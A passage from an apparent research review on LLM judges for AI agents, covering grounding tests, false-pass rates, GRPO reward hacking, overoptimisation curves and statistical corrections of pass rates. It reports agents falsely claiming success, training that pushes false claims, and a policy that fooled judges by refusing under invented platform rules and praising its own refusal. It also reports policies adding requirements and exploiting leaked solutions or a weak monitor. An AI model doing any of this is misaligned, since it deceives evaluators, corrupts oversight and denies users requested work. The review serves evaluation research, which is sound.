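Mohammadi's pairs are a simple intervention, since each faulty run differs from its original by one edit. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applies a more elaborate intervention to agents that analyse scientific data. Benchmarks for these agents supply a question and a dataset, then mark the answer against a fixed key. An agent may get the answer right by remembering it, although a correct answer is supposed to show that the agent worked it out from the data.

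Zhang and Li took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells and made several versions of each dataset. In one version they made only harmless edits, such as shuffling rows and changing labels. In another they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in a third they changed the evidence to support a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. They ran the same agents on every version.

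For one question, the agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. The answer was PECAM1, which the researchers had deleted from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway because it was the only option left, and it received full marks. Most of the questions could be answered without the data. The Claude agents got 95% right with the data and 83% without it. When the evidence supported a different answer, they gave that answer in only 61% of runs.

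The same runs can test the evaluators. The test compares a run on reversed data in which the agent followed the new evidence with one in which it didn't. An evaluator that rewards the use of evidence should score the first run higher nearly every time, and one that assigns scores at random would do so half the time. The benchmark's score was higher for the first run 11% of the time, with ties counted as half. Zhang and Li also tried two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which read a condensed record of the analysis and scored the first run higher 12% and 10% of the time, respectively. All three usually gave the better score to the agent that had ignored the data.

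The judges behind these figures had the original answer key, which was wrong for the reversed data, and nobody told them about the edit. They graded against the key, as graders normally do. When Zhang and Li asked them to grade whether the answer followed from the data instead, the figure rose above 70%, so much of the failure came from the criterion rather than an inability to read the analysis. Even with the new instruction, the judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence the researchers had removed.

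The agents' own reports were more informative than the judges under the standard instruction. Each agent had to state whether the data supported its answer. Agents claimed full support in 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer after a reversal, and in 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence. A developer could use this signal, at least while the agents gain nothing by overstating their support.

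Zhang and Li also prove that no evaluator can establish from a single run that an agent used the evidence. Two agents might produce the same analysis and answer on the original data, even though only one would have answered differently if the data had been different. The two bookings also look identical to the judge, but access to the database supplies the missing fact. Even a complete record of a run doesn't show what the agent would have done with other data, so someone has to run the agent again with different data.

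### When the judge misses the edit

An intervention test can also make a usable judge look ungrounded. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, study judges that check written reasoning about images. Suppose an explanation of a chart says a bar stands at 40 when it stands at 60. The tester redraws the bar at 40 and leaves the text alone. The explanation is now correct, so a grounded judge should change its verdict. The judge's grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits, minus the share that change when the tester re-encodes the image without altering its content.

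A judge that ignores images scores 0, but so does one that looks at the chart and misses the bar's new height. To tell these cases apart, Khanbayov and Kurban also show the judge the original image and have it score both the correct explanation and the one with the false claim. If it scores the correct one higher more than half the time, it must be using some information from the image, provided that the two texts are equally plausible on their own.

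In 35 of the 36 combinations of nine judges and four image sets, the grounding score was no higher than the detection rate on the original images. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 Vision on a set of science questions, where it detected every planted error but had a grounding score of 0. Anyone who relied on the grounding score alone would have rejected it. However, this set had only 22 questions, and a false statement about science may look wrong even without the picture, which would make the perfect detection rate weaker evidence.

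Under some assumptions about how the judge reads the image, its reading accuracy drops by D − F between the original and the edited images, where D is the detection rate on the originals and F is the share of verdicts that change after real edits. The grounding score is G = F − N, where N is the share of verdicts that change after harmless re-encoding. If a judge detects 90% of errors on the originals and changes its verdict after 60% of real edits and 10% of harmless ones, its grounding score is 0.5 and its reading accuracy has fallen by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score would then come from edits the judge couldn't read rather than from the judge ignoring the image.

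Text can cause the same confusion. In Im's main experiment, the judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a tester had changed an order's status beyond that point, the judge would have returned the same verdict however carefully it weighed the evidence. Im repeated the judgments with full transcripts to check for this, and the judge still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. Mohammadi records whether each fault alters what the judge receives, a sensible precaution for any test of this kind.

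### Errors that recur

The most common finding is that judges accept the agent's account of what it achieved. Advani gave five judge models about 300 customer-service runs, under five prompts, and measured how often a judge rated a falsely reported success as more suspicious than a real one. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 65%, where chance would give 50%. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They were much better at detecting failures that the agent admitted. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote these admissions in the style of a confident success, which changed roughly 20–25% of verdicts even though the runs had still failed.

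But confident closing messages can't be the whole explanation. When Advani deleted the closing message, the best judge improved only from 58% to 64%. The rest of the transcript evidently misled it too, or at least didn't help it. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on runs with known outcomes reached about 83% on new tasks, so the transcripts did contain usable clues.

Advani reports a similar failure on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's commands and scored 54% at best. This result is weaker than it seems because all the runs in that comparison had failed. A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed its task, would have marked every run as a failure and scored 50%.

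Lù and colleagues found that judges also accept the reasoning that agents write. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge credited it with a purchase.

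Checking every step doesn't protect against this. One of Mohammadi's faulty replies ends by claiming that the agent also cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no cancellation. The step-by-step judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one invented promise, an apology with a voucher, in all eight runs that contained it, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Sampling the judge three times and taking a majority vote didn't help, because most of the misses recurred in every sample.

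Judges can make similar mistakes for different reasons. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page but opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. Wang and colleagues examined a task with the same instruction and the same mistake, and found that the saved record didn't show where each product was on the page. Once they added the positions, the judge distinguished the right click from the wrong one. In the cereal case, by contrast, the record showed that the agent had stopped at the cart.

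### Are stronger judges better?

In AgentRewardBench, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the judge cut the number of false passes by about a third but raised the false-fail rate from 14% to 17%. Advani found no benefit from using DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two models trained to reason at length. All four models are now old.

Im's comparison includes a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each judge read the full transcripts of the 120 labelled runs, with or without the company's policy.

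| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy, Sol was right about task correctness in an estimated 74% of runs, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1-mini. It passed roughly 30% of the failures and failed roughly 23% of the successes, so it was no longer lenient, but a developer who used it would see many more good runs rejected. It still passed more than half of the forbidden changes.

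With the policy, Sol, the strongest judge, became too strict. It caught every forbidden change but rejected most of the correct runs, and its accuracy fell to 58%. The policy had made almost no difference to the weaker judges. Some of Sol's rejections may reflect a disagreement about the rule. The labellers counted a run as compliant if the agent corrected its missteps before the end, and a judge that counted every misstep against the agent would fail many of those runs. Im didn't test this explanation. The two labellers also found the policy hard to apply, and agreed on compliance in only 74% of runs even after clarifying the criterion.

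There is some evidence that stronger judges err less, but changing a judge's instructions can matter more than changing the model. With different instructions, the two recent judges in Zhang and Li's study went from rewarding the wrong run about nine times in ten to usually rewarding the right one.

### Agents that have not learned from the judge

None of these experiments trained an agent against the judge under test. Mohammadi's main runs followed a script, and the other agents were ordinary models doing their tasks. The error rates therefore measure how judges handle mistakes made by agents that aren't optimizing for the judge's approval.

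Training strengthens whatever behavior the judge rewards, so a kind of false pass that is rare in a test can become common during training. The 6% false-pass rate on WorkArena++, for example, measures how often the judge passed an ordinary agent's failures, not how hard it would be for an agent to learn to produce failures that pass. The consistency of Im's judge doesn't reduce this risk, because an agent can more easily learn to exploit an error that earns the reward every time.

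Advani's rewritten closing messages come closest to testing this, since they show that rewording alone can turn a fail into a pass. But the rewriting happened only once, after the run. Advani acknowledges that adversarially trained agents would require further defences.

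## What happens when agents are trained to satisfy the judge?

Once a developer uses a judge's verdicts as training rewards, a false-pass rate measured beforehand soon goes out of date.

Most of the experiments below train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy, the model being trained, makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

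Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to book a flight. Two succeed, one fails but claims success, and five fail openly. The judge passes the two successes and the false claim. The average score is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passed attempt gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.3. Training therefore reinforces the false claim exactly as much as the real bookings.

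Training pushes harder toward false claims on a task that the agent can't yet do. If seven attempts fail openly and one falsely claims success, the false claim gets about +2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a pass that is rare in its group. No attempt makes a real booking that training could reinforce, so the agent learns only to claim success. Once all eight attempts make the false claim and pass, every score equals the average, so the agent stops learning from that task and keeps making the claim.

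False passes are also often easier to produce than successes. An agent booking a flight has to search, fill in forms and pay, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. Saying that the flight is booked takes one sentence, so an agent that tries things at random will probably find this first.

In the earlier example of 100 runs, 50 succeeded, and the judge passed 48 of those and 10 of the failures, for a measured success rate of 58%. Suppose the agent trains against this judge and still succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, but its failures look better and the judge passes 36 of them. The measured rate rises to 84% while the true rate stays at 50%. The judge's model and instructions haven't changed, but its false-pass rate has risen from 20% to 72% and its accuracy has fallen from 88% to 62%. A developer who validated the judge on runs from before the training would still think it was 88% accurate.

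### Rising acceptance, flat accuracy

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judges accepted more of a model's answers as training went on, although the answers became no more accurate. Over 150 training steps, the share of a small model's answers that one judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while accuracy went from 61% to 59%. With a different judge and an even smaller model, acceptance rose from 59% to 94% and accuracy fell from 33% to 21%. Once acceptance levelled off, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76–99% of them. One answer that the strongest judge accepted gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

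The study also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. This improved the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the judge was the reason it had made no progress before. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct answers, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judge, though the judge may explain its decline.

Accuracy during training was misleading too. By a lenient count, the share of correct answers among those the larger model sampled for training rose from 51% to a peak of 74%, but its single most likely answers did not improve. Training had apparently made the model give its already likely answers more often, and taught it little that was new.

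Training doesn't always make an exploit more common. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) describes a pilot test with a model that turns questions into database queries. The researchers planted a table containing the answers to half the questions and taught the model to read it, which it did in about 17% of test samples. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the figure had fallen to 2%, even though reading the table was often rewarded. Attempts that read the table received an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for other attempts, so training favoured the others. The reward came from running the query, not from a judge, and there was only one training run for each reward. But the same reasoning should apply to judges, and the researchers note that a more informative test would use an exploit that gets a higher reward than solving the task, for example on questions the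 model can't answer.

*Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on a mixture of tasks, shows how much such exploits can contribute to the reward. In one early run, agents found leaked reference solutions to coding tasks and used them in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward, which are the ones that training reinforces. In another part of the training, a model-based grader penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. Training ran stably for 100 steps after the team made the execution checks stricter, shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls an immediate zero, but it isn't clear which change helped most.

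### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard mathematical description of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which are networks that output a score without a written verdict. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and called it the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then trained a language model to score well on a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

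They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no training at all. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from where it started as

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the original policy, π is the optimised one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If R(d) is the gain in the gold score, the curves that fitted their results were

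R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are positive and fitted to the data, with different values for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how much optimisation helps at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit later.

In both formulas, the gain in gold score rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gold score is 2.5 above its starting value at d = 5, back to that value at d = 10, and below it after that. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score generally keeps rising over the same range, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell that the peak has passed.

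The formulas are more useful for describing past results than for guiding new work, because fitting α and β requires the gold score, and a developer who had that wouldn't need the proxy. Their shape still helps in interpreting later experiments, since optimising against the same judge may work well in an experiment that stops early and do harm in one that continues.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from the early part of the curve in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They had judges pick the best of several answers to medical and scientific questions. The average gain over taking a single answer, as scored by a larger model, rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40. But best-of-n sampling moves the policy by a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so even 40 candidates reach a distance (the square root of KL) of at most about 1.6, while reinforcement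 learning can go much further.

### Policies that deceived the gold standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale repeated the gold-and-proxy design with language models as judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to varied user requests from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict its scores. Some gave a score straight away, while others reasoned first. Three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

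The judges that didn't reason produced the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the fall.

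When policies trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the gold-and-proxy method's standard, this is a success, because the policies satisfied both the judge they trained against and the gold judge, which stood in for the truth.

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. In one case, the user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, an assessment praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but the judge still gave high scores.

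The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The deceptive policy, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and mark down the other answer for missing them.

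A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict any of these results. The agreement figures below use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | What happened to the gold judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Stayed low or fell |
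| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well but led to opposite results. Of the two, only the fourth had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. It probably copied the gold judge's weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to deceive the fourth judge also learned to deceive the gold judge. Liu and colleagues emphasise that access to the reasoning was essential for high gold scores, but they did not directly test whether copied weaknesses were the cause.

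The result is a problem for the gold-and-proxy method in general. When the policies fooled only their own judge, the gold judge's scores revealed this, but when they fooled both judges, the measured curve looked like steady improvement, and only people reading the outputs discovered that it wasn't. In the earlier notation, the gold judge is another J, so the method still doesn't measure U.

Detailed criteria don't solve this problem by themselves. In the second row of the table, the gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, which improved agreement, but the policies still exploited the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from Scale Labs, finds that stronger verifiers (the judges that check each criterion) reduce reward hacking, unless the rubric leaves out important ways to fail. In that case, verifiers using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges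 without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria for whether something is present, but had become less accurate, concise and relevant.

### A team that shares one weak monitor

Training can also reward a whole team of agents. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, tested whether the way a team divides its reward affects how much it exploits the judge. The study was small, with one pair of models, 50 test problems and five training runs per condition.

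Three agents based on an 8-billion-parameter model discussed coding problems in a chat that their instructions described as private. A weaker 3-billion-parameter monitor read the chat and the final code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the reward. The monitor never saw the unit tests. Park ran those separately to check whether the code worked and did not use the results in training.

In one version, every agent received the team's full score. After 240 steps, these teams solved 50% of new problems, but the monitor gave them an average score of 0.75. In another, the monitor graded each agent separately, and the teams solved 48% with an average score of 0.73. A third version credited each agent with the difference it made to the score. Park calculated this by replacing one agent's contribution with a newly sampled one, leaving the others alone, and subtracting the monitor's new score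 from the old one. Those teams solved 60% of the problems and averaged 0.63, so their score nearly matched the share of problems they solved.

One possible reason this works, even though the credit still comes entirely from the monitor, is that the subtraction cancels errors that affect the whole discussion. The monitor's explanations often praised teamwork and presentation. In one case, it gave 0.8 to code that failed every test, on the grounds that the team had discussed and improved its work. If the monitor adds 0.2 for any orderly discussion, that 0.2 is in the score both before and after one agent's message is replaced, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. An error that depends on one agent's message, such as a convincing but false claim that the code works, would remain.

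In Park's results, the gap did not always grow with training. For the teams with individual grades, it fell from 0.31 halfway through training to 0.25 at the end, though it stayed much larger than under the third rule. Their monitor's scores may have been too high from the start. The clearer sign of trouble is that no version of the team improved on new problems between steps 120 and 240, while success on the training problems rose over the full run by 15 percentage points with shared scores and 13 with the difference rule.

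### Evidence that better judges train better agents

A training experiment in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* suggests that a judge's accuracy matters a good deal, even if training will find whatever errors remain. The researchers trained an Android phone agent on the easier tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark. They compared four sources of reward, keeping everything else the same, and ran each condition three times.

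| Reward source | Accuracy against human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The ordering is clear, but the score in the first row may be inflated. The built-in checker used to train that agent also graded the final agents, so any flaw in the checker that the agent learned to exploit would also have raised its test score. The three judges did not grade the final agents, and the most accurate judge produced the best agent of the three. This is encouraging, but a comparison of one better judge with two worse ones is too small to support much generalisation.

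*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that training with a judge's rewards can work about as well as training with an answer key. The judge was designed to express how sure it was of each answer, and it had no access to the correct answers. After 100 training steps, the policy solved 76.8% of a set of 500 maths problems, up from 72.2% before training. A policy trained with the answer key reached 76.9%. One trained with random rewards reached 72.8%, which suggests that most of the gain from the judge was real learning.

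These successes are compatible with the failures. In the study by Liu and colleagues, larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, so a better judge did produce a better policy for a while. Training with the calibrated judge lasted only 100 steps, while Liu and colleagues' most deceptive policies needed at least 700. The phone agents' results are taken from the best point in each run, so they leave out any later decline. A developer who can recognise that point and stop there will benefit from a more accurate judge, but recognising it requires a measure of the true outcome, which the phone study had in its built-in checker.

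### Which errors matter most?

A developer choosing a judge for training could look at its average accuracy, its precision (the share of runs it passes that really succeeded), or its errors on the outputs the policy learns to produce. Those errors matter most, but they are the hardest to measure in advance.

Training with a judge that is less accurate on average can produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained policies using judges that answered true or false on each criterion and judges that gave a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false answers in all four settings they examined, yet the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were small, such as from 0.557 to 0.589 on one set of research questions.

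The reason is probably how GRPO works. If a judge can only answer true or false, several of the eight attempts often get the same total, and the algorithm can't tell them apart. If all eight are tied, it learns nothing from them. Ratings reduced the number of ties in every setting. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) report something similar for an agent that answers medical questions from retrieved documents. They rewarded it using four checkers, which test whether a text supports a claim. Whether the agent could learn anything from a checker depended on how much the checker's verdicts varied during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data.

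A policy can learn only from a reward that gives its attempts different scores, but that reward may rank worse attempts above better ones. The scores in Zhang and colleagues' comparison came from GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies deceived. There is no sign that the much smaller policies in Zhang and colleagues' study also deceived it. Even so, their results show only that ratings helped the policies satisfy a larger judge, not that the answers improved.

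Precision is a more plausible guide, because false passes directly reward failure. The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges in the phone experiment were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 percentage points better on the easy tasks when each run was measured at its best point, but the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The researchers call the result suggestive. They also found that precision did not predict how well a judge ranks agents, so a good judge for a leaderboard isn't necessarily the best one for training.

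The other problem with precision is that it changes as the policy does. In the example of 100 runs, the judge's precision fell from 83% (48 of 58) before training to 57% (48 of 84) after it.

False rejections can do more harm than false passes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or decline to answer. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But when one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model learned to refuse 98% of new questions of this kind. The overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the loss. Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only those 12 verdicts by hand, which raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

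These errors matter more when they reward something the model can reuse. Accepting a wrong capital city helps the model on one question, whereas accepting a refusal helps it on a whole category, and in Liu and colleagues' study an invented policy that justified the refusal worked on almost any request. Two judges can therefore make the same number of errors and have very different effects on the model being trained, with more danger from a judge whose errors all reward the same habit.

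Whether a policy learns an exploit also depends on how often it produces the exploit by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict this before training from a judge's exposure, the number of exploits it rewards per training step. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 answers per step and 5 of them use a certain exploit. A judge that accepts the exploit 2% of the time rewards it once every ten steps on average. A judge that always accepts it rewards it five times per step, or 50 times as often. Yet on a test set drawn from the same answers, the two judges would differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

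In that study, the policy exploited a deliberately flawed judge in about 300 rewarded attempts, or about one per step over 300 steps. For a different judge, the researchers estimated fewer than 0.17 rewarded attempts per step, or at most about 50 over the same period, and they decided not to train against it. They expected this judge to hold up, which is reasonable but untested. The estimate is also based on tricks that someone has already thought of, and it is hard to imagine anyone listing the fake platform policy in advance.

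Exposure also changes during training, because rewarded tricks become more common. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trained a model to write research abstracts that would fool a judge, while training the judge to tell them from reference abstracts. The judge's accuracy on the model's latest abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on older ones stayed high throughout. A developer who tested the judge only on saved examples would have missed these failures. Finding them requires checking the model's current outputs against the truth.

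## Can a judge be corrected with a small set of known outcomes?

Finding out what happened in a run can take a lot of time or money, but developers can usually do it for some runs, for example by inspecting the database or paying an expert to go through a hundred transcripts. They can use these known outcomes to improve the judge's rubric, or leave the judge as it is and calculate how far its pass rate is from the true pass rate.

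### Rewriting the rubric

Quinn and colleagues developed RubricForge, a method that revises the rubric without changing the judge model. The judge starts with a generic hand-written rubric and scores four runs at a time. A language model then receives the runs that the judge got wrong, with their true outcomes, and writes a revised rubric. This model is instructed to describe evidence that appears in the run, such as an error from a tool. The judge tries promising revisions on separate validation runs. After about 200 judgments, the researchers freeze the rubric that best matched the validation outcomes, and the judge applies it to new tasks without seeing their outcomes.

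Revising the rubric for customer-service tasks took 85 labelled runs, and validating it took 26. The criteria in the final rubric are whether the agent authenticated the customer, verified the order, fulfilled the request with the customer's confirmation, used its tools without errors and communicated clearly.

Quinn and colleagues tested the new rubric on 62 runs of tasks that had not been used to develop it, and 52 of those runs had failed. False passes fell by a third, from 9 with the generic rubric to 6 with the new one, though the researchers describe the drop as about half. With both rubrics, the judge wrongly failed 8 of the 10 successful runs. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but marking every run as a failure would have scored 84%.

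The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three runs, and the new one was right each time. This is weak evidence, because three disagreements would all favour the same rubric a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good. On shopping tasks, the judge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failed runs with the new rubric, compared with 23 with the old one. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and nobody has tested whether a stronger one would gain more from the same rubric.

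One of the three runs resembles the flight booking. The booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The generic rubric passed the run, and the new one correctly failed it. However, the main criterion behind the new verdict was authentication, which has little to do with a payment error, so a developer who relied on the stated reason would have looked for the wrong fault.

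Labels can also do harm if a developer uses them carelessly. When the researchers simply added four labelled examples to the generic rubric, false passes rose from 9 to 17.

*JET* (2026) describes a broader version of the method, in which revisions can change the whole judge program, including how it prepares the trajectory and what it calculates from it. In principle, such a program could search the record for an error from the booking tool instead of relying on a model to notice it. As in RubricForge, the revisions end before the judge is used on the target tasks, where it still has to infer each outcome from the record.

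### Correcting the pass rate

Even if the judge keeps making mistakes, a developer who knows how often it makes them can correct the overall success rate. In the earlier example, the judge passed 58 of 100 runs, with a false-pass rate f of 20% and a false-fail rate m of 4%. Solving the earlier formula for the measured rate, q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, for the true rate p gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

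With the numbers from the example, this is (0.58 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.04 − 0.20) = 0.38/0.76, or 50%, the true success rate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for language-model judges. The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, when statisticians used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. In practice, f and m are unknown, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled.

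Those estimates are uncertain too. If a developer labels 50 failed runs, chance could easily put the estimated false-pass rate at 14% or 26% instead of 20%. The corrected success rate would then be 54% or 46%. The corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

The divisor in the formula, 0.76 in this example, is the share of successes that the judge passes minus the share of failures that it passes. Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. Dividing by a low index magnifies any error in the other figures. Im's customer-service judge passed 98.5% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes and 92% of those it scored as failures, so its index was about 0.06. The correction would turn an error of one percentage point in its pass rate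 into an error of about 16 points.

The correction also applies only to the average. The developer learns that about 50 of the 100 runs succeeded, but not which 10 of the 58 runs the judge passed actually failed. That is enough to report a success rate, but not to identify and help a customer whose flight is missing.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average verdict without estimating the two error rates separately. The developer has the judge score a large number of runs and labels a random sample of them with their true outcomes. The estimate is the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled runs, plus the average of outcome minus verdict on the labelled ones.

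Suppose the 100 runs in the example are the labelled sample, and the judge scores another 10,000 runs and passes 60% of them. The judge overstated success by 8 percentage points on the labelled runs, so the estimate of the agent's success rate is 60 − 8, or 52%.

This works however the judge makes its mistakes, as long as the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs the developer wants to measure. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. With N unlabelled runs and n labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is

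Var(verdict)/N + Var(outcome − verdict)/n.

With 10,000 verdicts, the first term almost disappears, and the standard error in the example is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5 points from the 100 labels alone. More verdicts can't reduce the second term, because they make the estimate of the judge's pass rate more precise without showing how wrong the judge is.

If the judge is bad enough, its verdicts add more noise than they remove. PPI++, a refined version of the method, avoids this by taking a weighted average of the estimate above and the plain average of the labels. It gives the judge more weight when its verdicts are more closely related to the outcomes, and almost none when they are unrelated. With the best possible weight, the result is never less precise than the estimate from the labels alone.

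### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true outcomes. An unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and the labels can make each label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 makes a label worth at most 1.3, a correlation of 0.7 about 2, and a correlation of 0.9 about 5. This is because ρ² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the verdicts account for, so the labels still have to account for the rest.

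For the judge in the 100-run example, ρ is about 0.77, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts can give as precise an estimate as about 245 labels alone. The verdicts of Im's judge had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the benchmark's scores. The limit is therefore 1.02, and a developer who used that judge would need almost as many labels as one who had no judge.

Dorner and colleagues also show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. The judge's accuracy here is the share of its verdicts that match the true outcomes, and the theorem assumes it is at least one half.

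For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the judge is right about 90 of the 100. If the judge passes every run, its verdicts contain no information. Its verdicts are most informative if it fails all 10 runs that really failed and wrongly fails 10 that succeeded. Half of its fail verdicts are then wrong. Even in this case, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth at most 1.8 labels without the judge.

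Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chat benchmark. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it was below 2, often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. The limit rose somewhat when judges could say how likely an answer was to be right, but it stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

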